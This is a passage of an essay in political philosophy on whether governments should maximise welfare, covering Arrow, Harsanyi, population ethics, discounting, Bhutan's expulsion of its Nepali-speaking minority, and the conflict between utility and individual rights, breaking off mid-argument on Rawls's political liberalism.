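Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three citizens rank a clinic, a road and a school. Ada ranks them clinic, road, school. Ben ranks them road, school, clinic, and Carla ranks them school, clinic, road. The clinic beats the road, the road beats the school, and the school beats the clinic, each by two votes to one. Parliaments avoid this cycle by voting in a fixed order, but then whoever sets the order can decide the result.

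Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out that the theorem depends on an often overlooked assumption, that nobody can compare one citizen's welfare with another's. Even if Ada could report that the clinic would improve her life twice as much as the road, the impossibility would remain as long as nobody could compare her gain with Ben's. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a government can aim at its citizens' welfare, but it rules out deriving that aim from their rankings alone. A government that wants to maximise welfare has to make the comparisons that Robbins called value judgements.

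### Harsanyi's theorem

Another economist, John Harsanyi, argued in 1955 that a government has to maximise a sum if it meets conditions that look modest. They concern choices between uncertain prospects, such as a reform that may succeed or fail:

- Each citizen's preferences among prospects obey the axioms of expected-utility theory. This means they are consistent enough for us to give every outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the prospect with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
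- The government's preferences among prospects obey the same axioms.
- If every citizen is indifferent between two prospects, so is the government, and if every citizen prefers one of them, so does the government.

It follows that the government ranks prospects by a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities,

V = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + a_NU_N.

The theorem doesn't require equal weights, so a government that counted Carla ten times as much as Ada could meet all three conditions. In another argument, Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any citizen. If she chooses between societies as expected-utility theory requires, she ranks them by average utility.

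The third condition is a problem for prioritarians. Suppose a scheme would give each citizen an even chance of ending up with a welfare of 9 or 2, while the alternative would leave everyone at 5 for certain. The scheme gives each citizen an average of 5.5, and suppose they all prefer it for that reason. A prioritarian who adds up the natural logarithms of welfare, a method that ranks risk-free outcomes as the geometric mean does, would reject the scheme against every citizen's preference, because the logarithms of 9 and 2 average about 1.45, while the logarithm of 5 is about 1.61.

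The second condition is easier to resist. If Ada and Ben both need the only available kidney and the government is indifferent about who gets it, the axioms require it to be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the kidney to Ben. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin is fairer because it gives Ada a chance.

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem may not be about welfare. The economists Fleurbaey and Mongin quote him calling one of Harsanyi's results "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it shows how we can write certain preferences down. Suppose Ada is indifferent between £20,000 a year for certain and a coin toss between £10,000 and £40,000. Her utility for £20,000 must then lie halfway between her utilities for the other two amounts. But her life on £20,000 may go nearly as well as on £40,000, or barely better than on £10,000, since her choice also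 reflects how she feels about risk. If each citizen's utility were the logarithm of her welfare, all of Harsanyi's conditions could hold, and a government that gave the citizens equal weights would choose policy B. Adding logarithms ranks policies in the same order as multiplying welfare levels, so Harsanyi's sum could be a prioritarian rule.

Hilary Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, replies that this objection assumes "wellbeing" already names a precise quantity, which utility may or may not match. She argues that the word has never been that precise. If it doesn't pick out one quantity, Harsanyi can use it to mean utility, and nobody could coherently ask him for more. John Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, examines a different defence of Harsanyi. He concedes that he and Sen had overlooked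 a feature of expected-utility theory, but still thinks the defence falls short.

Greaves's reply does little to help a government that adds up WELLBYs, because that government has already chosen a different quantity, people's ratings of their own lives. To rely on Harsanyi, it would have to show that those ratings rise in proportion to the utilities that explain how people choose between risks.

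### Foreigners and migrants

All these rules assume that it is already settled whose lives count. Semple says that policy-makers must decide for themselves whether to count foreigners and people not yet born, and how much. His example is a war to depose a foreign dictator. If the country's own citizens would lose 100,000 WELLBYs and foreigners would gain a million, the war is worth fighting by this standard only if a foreigner's WELLBY counts for more than a tenth of a citizen's.

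Migration is harder because it changes the list. Suppose policy B is in force, so that Ada, Ben and Carla are at 5, 6 and 7. Dev, who lives abroad at 3, applies to join them. He would rise to 5, and nobody else would gain or lose. A government that counts only its existing citizens should be indifferent. One that counts everybody everywhere should value his arrival at 2 points. One that adds up the welfare of residents should value it at 5, because it ignores the welfare he would have had abroad. One that goes by the average of its residents should refuse him, because the average would fall from 6 to 5.75.

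Goodin's division of labour between states does not support any one of these over the others, because it explains why a state should look after its own citizens but not what it should do when someone asks to become one.

### How many people there should be

Births raise the question of numbers more directly, because a child who is never born doesn't live somewhere else instead. Frijters and colleagues describe two extreme views. The first is that only the distribution of welfare among the people who are born matters, so a world of one million people is as good as a world of seven billion who are equally happy. The second is that total welfare matters, so a government should prefer to treble the number of births even if that halved the WELLBYs of each person born, because the total would still rise by half.

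This calculation depends heavily on the zero point, the level of life satisfaction at which a life is no better than death. Suppose life satisfaction drops from 6 to 3 as births treble. If the zero point is 0, one life at 6 is worth 6 points a year, and three lives at 3 are worth 9 in total. If the zero point is 2, the figures are 4 and 3, and the government should leave the birth rate alone. The two options tie when the zero point is 1.5, and surveys are nowhere near precise enough to show whether it is above or below that.

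Now suppose the government trebles the population six times, and each trebling raises total welfare by half. There are then 729 times as many people, each with one sixty-fourth of the welfare people had at the start, and the total is more than eleven times what it was. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit showed that the total view implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, however large, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

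Some utilitarians accept this conclusion, arguing that our intuitions about such enormous numbers are unreliable. No country has room for 729 times its population, so a government need never face the extreme case, but it does face the first steps. If its aim is to maximise the total, it should let its citizens' lives get worse whenever that would allow enough additional people to live there.

Maximising average welfare avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but has other counterintuitive implications. It implies that a couple make things worse by having a happy child if she will be slightly less happy than the average citizen. It also implies that in a country where everyone is in agony, with a welfare level of −10, adding a child at −9 makes things better because it raises the average.

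A compromise is to count each life as its welfare minus some critical level. If that level is 1 point above zero, a billion lives at 0.1 have a large negative value, and the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow. But a life at 0.5 then counts as −0.5, even though it is worth living for that person. Thirty such lives count as −15, while one life of torment at −10 counts as −11. Under this rule, a government that had to add either thirty people with modestly good lives or one person in torment should add the person in torment.

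Frijters and colleagues think most people would take an intermediate position, and that few liberals would want the state to do more about births than offer mild incentives. That is sensible advice about what a government may do to its citizens, but it gives officials designing a child benefit no way to value the resulting births.

### People who live later

A government that counted only people who will exist whatever it decides would have almost no reason to save anything for distant generations. Parfit showed that very few future people meet this condition. If a government uses up its oil and soil in fifty years, it changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After two centuries, hardly anyone alive would have been born under a more careful policy. These people live badly, but the policy hasn't made them worse off, since they would not have existed without it.

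A government that does count future people has to decide how much weight to give them. Economists usually multiply welfare t years from now by a factor that shrinks as t grows. In 2019 the British Treasury discounted future benefits by 3.5 per cent a year. According to Frijters and colleagues, 2 percentage points of that reflected the expectation that people will be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. Another point covered the risk that a catastrophe would prevent the benefits from arriving, and the last half point was included because people now alive care less about those who come later.

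The first component doesn't apply to welfare, because a WELLBY is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. That leaves 1.5 per cent. It makes a great difference in the long run:

| Yearly rate | Value today of 100 WELLBYs in 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 per cent | 18 | 3 |
| 1.5 per cent | 48 | 23 |
| 0.5 per cent | 78 | 61 |

Allowing for catastrophes is compatible with counting everyone equally, because it only reflects the chance that future people won't be there to benefit. The half point for caring less is not compatible with it, because someone who lives 139 years from now would count half as much as someone alive today, only because of the date. Berdoz and Wattenhofer justify their own discount factor by saying that people prefer immediate rewards. That preference may be a reason to give Ben his pension sooner, but not to care less about his great-grandchildren.

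Yet a government that doesn't discount future welfare at all may be unable to rank policies by total welfare. If the future has no end and welfare always stays above zero by some fixed amount, the total is infinite under every policy. Discounting for the risk of catastrophe is probably enough to keep the total finite, but the ranking then depends on an estimate of how long a society will last.

### Raising the average by removing people

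A government that judges itself by its residents' average wellbeing can also raise that average by expelling people who fall below it. Suppose five people in a country have a wellbeing of 6 and a sixth has a wellbeing of 3, so that the average is 5.5. If the government expels the sixth, the average rises to 6. His wellbeing may fall to 1 in a refugee camp across the border, but he is no longer counted in the national survey.

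Bhutan, which now has Gross National Happiness in its constitution, forced out a large part of its Nepali-speaking minority around 1990. According to Human Rights Watch's *Last Hope*, many of them had become eligible for citizenship under a 1958 law, but the government tightened the rules in 1977 and again in 1985. In 1988 it held a census only in the south, where most of them lived. Officials accepted people as citizens only if they had papers, such as tax receipts, that proved residence in 1958 itself. They rejected papers from 1957 and 1959 and disregarded citizenship cards that the state had issued after the previous census. After mass protests in 1990, the government closed schools and suspended health services in the south, and arrested thousands of people. Refugees told Human Rights Watch that soldiers had made them sign "voluntary migration forms", and one man said he was ordered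 to smile for the photograph.

The U.S. Committee for Refugees' *World Refugee Survey 2000* counted about 125,000 Bhutanese refugees in 1999, most of whom had fled between late 1990 and 1992. The journalist Kai Bird writes in *The Enigma of Bhutan* (2012) that the country expelled nearly one-sixth of its population. Later figures suggest that this is about right. In 2005 Bhutan counted 634,982 residents, and about 106,000 refugees were living in camps in Nepal, so the refugees made up 14 per cent of the combined total. Adding Human Rights Watch's estimates of unregistered refugees in Nepal and India raises the share to between 17 and 19 per cent. The refugee figures include children born in exile, so this is only a rough check.

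In a 1993 publication that Human Rights Watch quotes, Bhutan's home ministry denied that the trouble had anything to do with democracy or human rights. It accused the ethnic Nepalis of immigrating illegally to outnumber everyone else and take power. It said that most people in the camps had left voluntarily and given up their citizenship. It also said, as Amnesty International records, that "anti-nationals" had frightened some into leaving. The foreign minister told the BBC in 1992 that most of the camps' residents were not really refugees, according to Himal Southasian's *Refugee of Jhapa*.

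Some people in the camps may never have been citizens. But Amnesty International (1994) pointed out that Bhutan had agreed with Nepal to sort the camps' residents into four categories, including genuine Bhutanese who had been forced into exile. By agreeing to that category, Bhutan conceded that some residents might belong in it. The two countries then checked only one of the seven camps, and no refugee had returned through the process by the time of Human Rights Watch's report.

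The government's stated reasons were about culture and political power, and it built its happiness index only later. But the index covers only the people who remained. Closed schools and clinics would tend to make the Nepali speakers less happy than other residents. If they were less happy, average happiness rose when they left, even though no one's life had improved.

A partial remedy is for a government to fix the list of people before it acts and keep counting everyone on it, wherever they end up. In the example with six people, the man in the camp would then still count, at 1, so expelling him would lower the average from 5.5 to about 5.2. This would stop a government from improving its score by expelling people it recognises as its own. But before Bhutan's officials forced people out, they had classified many of them as illegal immigrants in the census, and a government devoted to its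 citizens would not have counted those people's welfare.

The dispute over who belongs on the list has continued beyond the first generation in the camps. In 2025 the United States deported ten Bhutanese refugees to Bhutan, which expelled them again. Giri (2025) reports in *As Bhutan disowns, Nepal in a fix over 4 US-deported refugees* that four of them crossed India into Nepal, where the immigration authorities took them into custody.

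## Conflict with individual rights

Suppose Bhutan's government had still counted the families it expelled, and the gains to the people who stayed had outweighed the families' losses. Most people would still say that the government had no right to drive the families from their homes. A utilitarian can't say this directly, because if rights matter only for their effects on total welfare, a large enough gain to others can always justify violating one.

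### The distinction between persons

Ada may sensibly take a painful course of injections in March so that she is well by June. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) says that people arrive at utilitarianism most naturally by applying the same reasoning to a whole society, which then accepts losses to some members for the sake of larger gains to others. They picture an impartial spectator who feels everybody's desires as if they were his own and arranges them into a single system. Rawls objects that this fuses many people into one. His charge amounts to the following argument:

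1. It can be rational for one person to accept a loss for a larger gain to herself, because she gets both.
2. When one person loses so that another can gain, nobody gets both.
3. So the reason that justifies such a trade within a life does not justify it between lives.
4. Utilitarians treat the two trades alike, since only the total matters to them.

So utilitarians let some people lose for the sake of others without having justified it.

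Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that many arguments for utilitarianism do not start from the analogy with a single life. Harsanyi's theorem, for example, does not, although it requires a government to choose as consistently as one rational person would. If utilitarians have other arguments, they may also have the justification that critics say is missing. A critic would then have to explain what is wrong with trading one person's loss for another's gain.

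Nozick objected that a person who is made to give something up for others gets nothing back. "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives", he wrote (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2022), so there is no larger person, society, who recovers the loss elsewhere. Chappell and Meissner answer that each person who would benefit also has only one life. They quote Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that anyone in favour of taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts that one person may lose something for another's benefit. This is a good reply to Rawls, whose own principles demand such sacrifices from the wealthy, but it doesn't work against Nozick, because he opposes the tax.

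Another objection is that utilitarians treat people as replaceable. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough antidote for one of two poisoned people and feels as indifferent between them as between a $20 bill and two tens. They agree that something is wrong with Connie, but deny that utilitarians must be like her. A utilitarian can care about each person's welfare separately and regret the loss to the person she doesn't save, while still comparing the two. Similarly, an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others may regret losing it.

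Some critics instead object to adding up many small benefits. In T. M. Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped and in severe pain in a television station's transmitter room, and the station can free him only by interrupting a football match that millions are enjoying. Most people would free Jones, however many are watching. Yet Derek Parfit showed that a general refusal to add small benefits can leave everyone worse off. If a government with about a million citizens can give either one person an extra year of life or everyone else an extra minute, it might always choose the year. If it makes that choice once for each citizen, everyone gains a year. If it had chosen the minutes every time, everyone would have gained about a million minutes, which is nearly two years.

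Parfit's example gives a health ministry a strong reason to count small benefits. But the example concerns whom to help, and nobody put Jones in the transmitter room. If the station had tied him to the equipment because his body improved the signal, most people would object much more strongly, even if his pain and the viewers' pleasure were the same.

Rawls also asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or religion. He thinks people who regard one another as equals would be unlikely to accept worse prospects for some just to give others a larger total of advantages. In his view, they would choose equal basic rights first, and then allow only those economic inequalities that benefit everyone, particularly the worst off. But Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being anybody, chooses the highest average utility.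 They disagree partly about how much risk such a person should take, so the idea of a fair choice does not by itself rule out utilitarianism.

### Three test cases

A crime has enraged a town, and a mob will kill ten people tonight unless the police produce a culprit. The police chief can't find the real culprit, but he could frame a vagrant with no family, and a court would hang the vagrant. Suppose the vagrant and the ten others each have forty years left at a life satisfaction of 6, and 0 is the level at which life is no better than death. The hanging would lose 240 WELLBYs and save 2,400.

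Goodin answered that people find out about such framings and stop trusting the law. If exposure would reduce the public's wellbeing by 50,000 WELLBYs through lost security, the chief has to multiply that loss by the chance of exposure. Framing the vagrant still raises the expected total if the chance is below 2,160 ÷ 50,000, or about 4 per cent. So the vagrant's protection depends on how well the police keep secrets. J. J. C. Smart, in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against*, admitted that if such a case ever arose, a utilitarian would have to accept the injustice. Giving priority to the worse off does not help the vagrant either, since the mob's victims would lose as much as he does and there are more of them.

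Nozick's utility monster is a problem for maximising total welfare, but not for every form of welfarism. The monster gains far more welfare from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Suppose a government has £100,000 to divide among nine ordinary citizens and one monster, and each £1,000 gives a citizen 1 unit of welfare and the monster 10. A government that maximises total welfare gives the monster everything. One that maximises the geometric mean of welfare gives everybody £10,000, because the monster's tenfold advantage multiplies the product of everyone's welfare by ten under every division, so the ranking of divisions stays the same. One that maximises the welfare of the worst-off gives the monster only about £1,100.

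Parfit replied that we can't really imagine a life so much better than ours, so we shouldn't trust our reactions to it. But a milder version of the case is common. Suppose Ada has an illness, and at any given income, extra money does her half as much good as it would do Ben. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a government that divides £60,000 between them to maximise their total welfare will give Ben £40,000 and Ada £20,000.

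A sect of 1,000 people might worship in a way that disgusts the country's other million citizens. A ban would lower each member's life satisfaction from 6 to 4, a loss of 2,000 WELLBYs a year. If everyone else is at 7 and would gain just 0.003 points from the ban, their gains total 3,000. A government that maximises the sum should ban the worship, and so should one that maximises the geometric mean, though only narrowly. A rule that gives even more weight to low levels would protect the sect at these numbers, but as long as that weight is finite, the gains of a large enough majority would outweigh the sect's losses.

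Rawls observes that a utilitarian has to count the satisfaction people get from others having less liberty, and weigh it by its intensity like any other satisfaction. She can reject a policy that provides it only if another policy would produce more satisfaction overall. In Rawls's own theory this satisfaction has no value, because nobody can obtain it without violating a principle that everyone would have agreed to. Rawls also counts the injustice of religious intolerance among the convictions that any theory of justice has to fit. A utilitarian who objects that a conviction is not an argument relies on convictions herself, such as that suffering is bad.

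### Side constraints and trumps

A defender of the sect could say its members have a right to worship, but a right can limit the pursuit of welfare in more than one way.

Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person whatever good would come of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that he held these rights to come before any social contract and to bind groups and governments as well as individuals. A government that respects a side constraint rules out some options before it asks which of the others is best.

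Obeying a side constraint differs from trying to minimise violations of rights. The mob would violate ten people's right to life and the police chief only one person's, so an official who wanted to minimise violations would frame the vagrant, but an official under a side constraint may not. Critics find this paradoxical, because if violations are so bad, it seems odd to forbid one that would prevent ten. Nozick replied that the constraint reflects each person's status as someone others may not use without consent, and the vagrant keeps that status even when the mob threatens other people. He left open whether a constraint still holds when keeping it would lead to a catastrophe.

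Constraints are also difficult to apply to risk. Every criminal court convicts some innocent people, so a constraint against ever punishing the innocent would close the courts. A constraint against punishing people the government knows to be innocent would keep the courts open and still protect the vagrant, but it would not stop a government from lowering the standard of proof until it convicted one innocent person in five. Somebody has to decide how much risk of a wrongful conviction is acceptable, and it is hard to see how to do so without weighing consequences.

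Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), compared rights to trumps in a card game. If Ben has a right to publish a pamphlet, officials may not stop him merely because the community would be a little better off without it. Dworkin thought officials could override a right to protect a competing right or prevent a catastrophe, so rights in his sense are less strict than absolute side constraints.

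Dworkin also argued that utilitarians have a reason to accept such rights. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern what one gets oneself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. Suppose ten citizens want a swimming pool and twelve want a theatre. Five others never swim, but they back the pool because they admire athletes and think actors immoral. The pool wins by fifteen to twelve. Dworkin thought this in effect counted the swimmers twice, once for their own wishes and again for the wishes of people who approve of them, which violates the utilitarian principle that each person counts for one. A government would do best to ignore external preferences, but it can't tell from people's votes which preferences are external. Dworkin therefore proposed giving people rights in matters where external preferences are likely to decide the outcome, such as religion,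 speech and sex.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected this in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979; reprinted in Nino's collection *Rights*, 1992), denying that anyone is counted twice. The five supporters of the pool each have one preference, and a government that ignored it would not be counting them at all. Hart seems right about the counting. A defender of Dworkin can still say that what the sect's neighbours think of its worship is the wrong kind of reason for a ban, but that is a claim about what citizens owe one another rather than about how they are counted.

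Dworkin's argument also protects less than it first appears to. If a million citizens want the sect's temple closed because its bells wake them, their preference is personal, and his argument gives no reason to ignore it. A government that measures welfare by life satisfaction would also struggle to apply his filter. If a citizen rates her life 6.997 instead of 7, the government can't tell from her rating whether disgust at her neighbours accounts for the difference.

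### Two readers and one book

A society may have to ignore people's preferences about other people's lives if it is to allow any liberty at all. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even a very small amount of liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer one option to another whenever everybody does.

His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy the thought of Prude having to read it even more.

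| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If the only question is whether Prude reads the book or nobody does, a liberal will leave the choice to Prude, who would rather not read it, so society should rank "nobody" above "Prude". If the question is whether Lewd reads it or nobody does, a liberal will leave the choice to Lewd, who would rather read it, so society should rank "Lewd" above "nobody". Yet both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by the Pareto principle society should rank "Prude" above "Lewd". The ranking is therefore circular, and whichever option is chosen, society should prefer another.

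The general theorem is that no rule can avoid such circles if it meets three conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings people have, it must obey the Pareto principle, and it must give at least two people one pair of options each on which their own preference, whichever way it goes, settles society's ranking. In the proof, the first person's pair is x and y, and the second person's is z and w.

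- If the two pairs are the same, the rule contradicts itself whenever the two people disagree.
- If the pairs share one option, the book supplies the proof. "Nobody" is the shared option, and any two such people could have the rankings in the table.
- If the pairs share nothing, suppose the first person ranks the options w, x, y, z and the second ranks them y, z, w, x, and everyone else agrees that w is better than x and y is better than z. The first person's right puts x above y, and the second person's right puts z above w. By the Pareto principle, y is above z and w is above x. So x is above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x.

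Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result does not require the ranking of two options to ignore third options. The result matters for the welfare standard because the sum, the geometric mean and the lowest level of welfare all rise when everybody's welfare rises. If welfare consists of satisfied preferences of every kind, a government that uses any of these measures must prefer that Prude read the book rather than Lewd, and it may have to order Prude to read it.

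Hillinger and Lapham, two early critics, said Sen had misunderstood liberalism. On their account, it makes no general presumption in favour of a person's choice when that choice affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971) replied that liberals would then defend a freedom only while nobody objects to it, and would have nothing to say about minorities or privacy. He called this principle an "empty box". His reply is convincing, since the sect needs its right precisely because a million people object.

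Allan Gibbard (1974) proposed that people should be able to waive their rights. Prude can foresee that if he insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, the outcome Prude likes least. So he gives up his right and reads it himself. This suits two people who want to strike a bargain, but it may need unpleasant policing, because once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude would prefer not to read it, and somebody would have to check that he did. Prude might also refuse to bargain over what he reads, and the Pareto principle would still rank his reading the book above Lewd's reading it.

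Nozick argued that rights don't rank options. Each person decides the matters he has a right to decide, and society chooses among the options that remain. Prude decides not to read the book and Lewd decides to read it, which leaves society nothing to choose. This removes the circle, but both men would have preferred that Prude read the book. Nozick's approach therefore protects liberty by giving up the Pareto principle where the two conflict.

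Dworkin's distinction offers another way to reconcile liberty with the Pareto principle. If we ignore what each man wants the other to read, Prude is better off without the book and Lewd is better off with it, so both principles favour that outcome. This works if welfare consists only of satisfied preferences about one's own life, but not if it consists of feelings and Lewd would feel happier picturing Prude's embarrassment. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for social choice than on people learning to respect each other's choices.

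Later writers have found the conflict in other versions of liberalism. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (List, 2004) argues that it also affects Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, which holds that people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has extended Sen's theorem to cases where people describe the same options differently.

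### The utilitarian defence of rights

Utilitarians can answer that they have always valued rights, but not as limits on the pursuit of welfare. Bentham called natural rights "nonsense upon stilts", but he thought legal rights indispensable because people's happiness depends largely on what they expect of the future. If the state seizes a baker's ovens, she suffers both the loss and the disappointment, and other shopkeepers who hear of it start to worry and perhaps invest less.

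For this reason Bentham generally put security before equality, even though he agreed that money does more good to the poor than to the rich. He preferred to redistribute wealth when its owner died, since the owner could no longer be disappointed and distant relatives may not have been counting on it. The argument from security is a good defence of rights whose violation frightens most people. It is weaker for a right that only an unpopular group needs, because the majority can watch the police close the sect's temple without fearing for their own churches.

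John Stuart Mill gave security a similar role. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he wrote that a person has a right to something when society ought to defend their possession of it, and that the reason for defending it is general utility. He thought justice has special force because it protects security. People can do without most other goods if they must, but without security they can't rely on keeping anything beyond the present moment. Rawls says that on the utilitarian view, our belief that rights come first is a "socially useful illusion". Mill would dispute the word "illusion", since he thought rights do deserve priority over ordinary conveniences, though he based that priority on what rights do for welfare.

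In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. He asked whether a country with a Muslim majority may forbid eating pork because the majority finds it disgusting. He thought not, because a person's feeling for his own opinion is not comparable to another person's offence at his holding it. This protects the sect, but it is hard to reconcile with counting all feelings alike, since the million citizens' offence is real and unpleasant. Mill said he was appealing to utility in the largest sense, based on the permanent interests of human beings as creatures who can develop. His conclusion requires those interests to outweigh the offence, however widespread it is.

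Experience supports the claim that recognised rights are useful. Nino recalls that under the Argentine military regime of 1976 to 1983, which killed at least 9,000 people, lawyers went to court over rights that even the regime's own laws recognised. The courts, including the Supreme Court, sometimes ordered the release of people held unjustly. The regime did not treat those rights as binding, but they still helped some prisoners because judges and lawyers took them seriously without first asking whether each release would raise total welfare.

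Drawing on Christopher Woodard's work, Schultz-Bergin argues that people should obey even mistaken laws to sustain a useful pattern of behaviour. The same argument applies to rights. An official has a pattern-based reason to respect property, whoever owns it, because doing so helps sustain a useful practice. This reason depends on the practice existing, whereas traditional rule utilitarians follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them, whether or not anyone does. The official also has act-based reasons, which come from the direct consequences of her actions, and in an emergency these can outweigh the pattern-based reason. Schultz-Bergin adds that such exceptions must be rare, or they will destroy the practice.

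Whether this protects the vagrant depends on why a pattern gives the police chief a reason not to frame him. If the reason is only that framing an innocent man would weaken the practice of fair trials, the chief should frame him when the secret will never leak, because the practice would suffer little damage. If the chief has a reason to play his part in the practice whether or not his own act affects it, the vagrant's right may hold even when violating it would lead to a better outcome overall. But the chief would then no longer be choosing the act with the best consequences, and it would take a strong reason to outweigh ten lives. Schultz-Bergin allows the hiker to break into the cabin, so he would need to explain why the chief may not frame the vagrant to save ten people from a mob.

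Pattern-based reasons may protect the sect less well. If the country has never tolerated it and most citizens do not intend to start, an official has no practice to join and little prospect of creating one. These reasons are then weakest in the countries where an unpopular minority most needs them. An official might still appeal to a wider practice of tolerating religions, if the country has one.

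Utilitarians can also say that officials shouldn't trust their own judgement that they face an exception. Suppose that when officials think breaking a right would raise the total, they are correct six times in ten. A correct decision to break it gains 100 WELLBYs, and a mistaken one loses 300. Each violation then lowers the total by an average of 60 WELLBYs, so officials do better by never breaking the right. In practice this may be the best utilitarian argument for firm rights, because officials under pressure from a mob are unlikely to judge well. But the argument depends on their error rate, and in this example officials who were correct more than three times in four would do better without the ban.

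### A ruler with perfect knowledge

Mill's case for liberty depends partly on error too. Schultz-Bergin restates it as three claims.

- **Our knowledge of welfare is incomplete.** We are still learning what is good for people in general, and what fulfils one person may not fulfil another. People need room to find out what suits them, and others can learn from their experiments.
- **Each person is the best judge of her own welfare.** She can be wrong, but she is more likely to be right than an official who doesn't know her. She cares more about the answer, pays for her own mistakes and can change course faster than a government.
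- **Choosing is part of living well.** People get more from a worthwhile project if they appreciate its value, which is harder when somebody has forced it on them. Considering different ways of life and choosing among them is also good in itself.

Suppose a ruler knows everything about what makes lives go well, both in general and for each citizen. She doesn't need people to experiment, because she already knows how the experiments would turn out. She is also a better judge of Ben's welfare than Ben is, and if she cares about it as much as he does, his concern for himself is no longer a reason to let him decide. Schultz-Bergin concludes that only the claim about choosing would still strongly support liberty.

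How far the welfare standard supports individual freedom depends on how much choosing for oneself adds to welfare. Suppose Ben wants to be a carpenter. That life would rate 6 for welfare, including 1 point for having chosen it. The ruler knows that his life as a nurse would rate 8, even if she forced him into it. By the welfare standard, she should make him a nurse. If choosing were worth 4 points, carpentry would rate 9 and she should leave him alone. Schultz-Bergin expects a society that maximises welfare to leave people free, but that requires choosing to be worth more than people usually lose by choosing badly. He gives reasons to think choosing is valuable, but none to think it is valuable enough to outweigh those losses.

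The ruler might not need force. She knows which leaflet, which chance meeting and which week of bad weather would lead Ben to choose nursing on his own. He would consider his options, choose one and appreciate its value, and his life might rate 9. If this still seems wrong, something more than choosing must matter. Raz holds that an autonomous life also requires independence, which manipulation takes away. On that view, the ruler could give Ben more information but could not arrange his circumstances so that he chooses nursing. She may have to let him become a carpenter if independence is worth more to him than the better career.

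That would protect Ben only while his choices mainly affect himself. The sect's members also choose how to live, and the ruler would count what they lose when she bans their worship, but she would weigh it against a million people's disgust. The vagrant would have even less protection, because the ruler would know for certain whether anyone would discover his innocence, and each of the ten people in danger from the mob has as many choices ahead as he does.

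## Disagreement about the good and the authority to rule

Even a ruler who knows what makes lives go well may be wrong to aim at that alone, and her knowledge may give her no right to rule. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin denied that there is a single ultimate good to maximise. Rawls argued that even if there were one, a state could not impose it on citizens who reasonably reject it. Other critics hold that it matters who decides, even when the outcomes are good. People often treat these objections as one, but a good reply to one may not answer the others.

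### Goods without a common scale

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Berlin argued that people pursue many ultimate ends, that these ends can conflict, and that more knowledge would not remove the conflict. A country that gives up some liberty to gain security may have chosen well, but it still has less liberty than before. This thesis, value pluralism, supports the following argument:

1. There are several ultimate goods, such as liberty, equality, knowledge and happiness.
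2. A government can often have more of one only by accepting less of another.
3. No common scale ranks all the possible combinations.

So there is no single quantity that a government should always maximise.

Joseph Raz proposed a test for whether two options lack a common scale. Suppose a city can fund either a hospice or an archive of a dying language, and its officials judge that neither is better. If the two were equally good, adding one bed to the hospice would make it better than the archive. If the officials still can't rank them with the extra bed, the two were never equally good. An objective function can't represent this judgement, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the hospice and the archive both score 50 and the bed adds a point, the function ranks the hospice higher.

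A welfarist can reply that the officials don't know which option is better. Someone who can't tell which of two jars holds more coins will still be unsure after adding a coin to one of them, even though one count can be ranked against the other. Raz's test therefore doesn't prove that there is no common scale, but anyone who believes in one has to claim that every such hesitation comes from ignorance of a fact.

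Welfarists more often reply that every government already trades goods off in its budget, so it should at least do so consistently. Suppose the police search people to prevent burglaries. In the city centre they prevent one burglary for every 50 searches, and in the suburbs one for every 10. If they made 50 fewer searches in the centre and 20 more in the suburbs, they would allow one extra burglary and prevent two. With 30 fewer searches and one fewer burglary overall, the country would have more liberty and more security.

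No pluralist should object to that. But once the police have made all such improvements, somebody has to decide how many searches a prevented burglary is worth. The police could apply a rate of either 15 or 40 consistently. A budget shows which rate a government used, but that isn't evidence that the rate was correct.

Pluralism doesn't favour liberty, either. If no scale ranks liberty against security, a government that chooses security has not miscalculated. The pluralist can say only that adding up welfare won't settle every conflict. Landes (2013), in *Happiness and Politics*, distinguishes this objection from the technical one that nobody can yet add up happiness across people. Better measurement might answer the technical objection, but it wouldn't show whether a government should sacrifice other goods to happiness.

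### Citizens who reasonably disagree

Rawls's argument in *Political Liberalism* (1993) works even if happiness is the only ultimate good. People who think carefully and in good faith would still disagree about that, because the evidence is hard to weigh, the concepts are vague and people's experiences differ. Rawls called this "reasonable pluralism", which makes it easy to confuse with Berlin's thesis. Berlin was making a claim about goods, and Rawls was making one about citizens. His argument runs roughly as follows:

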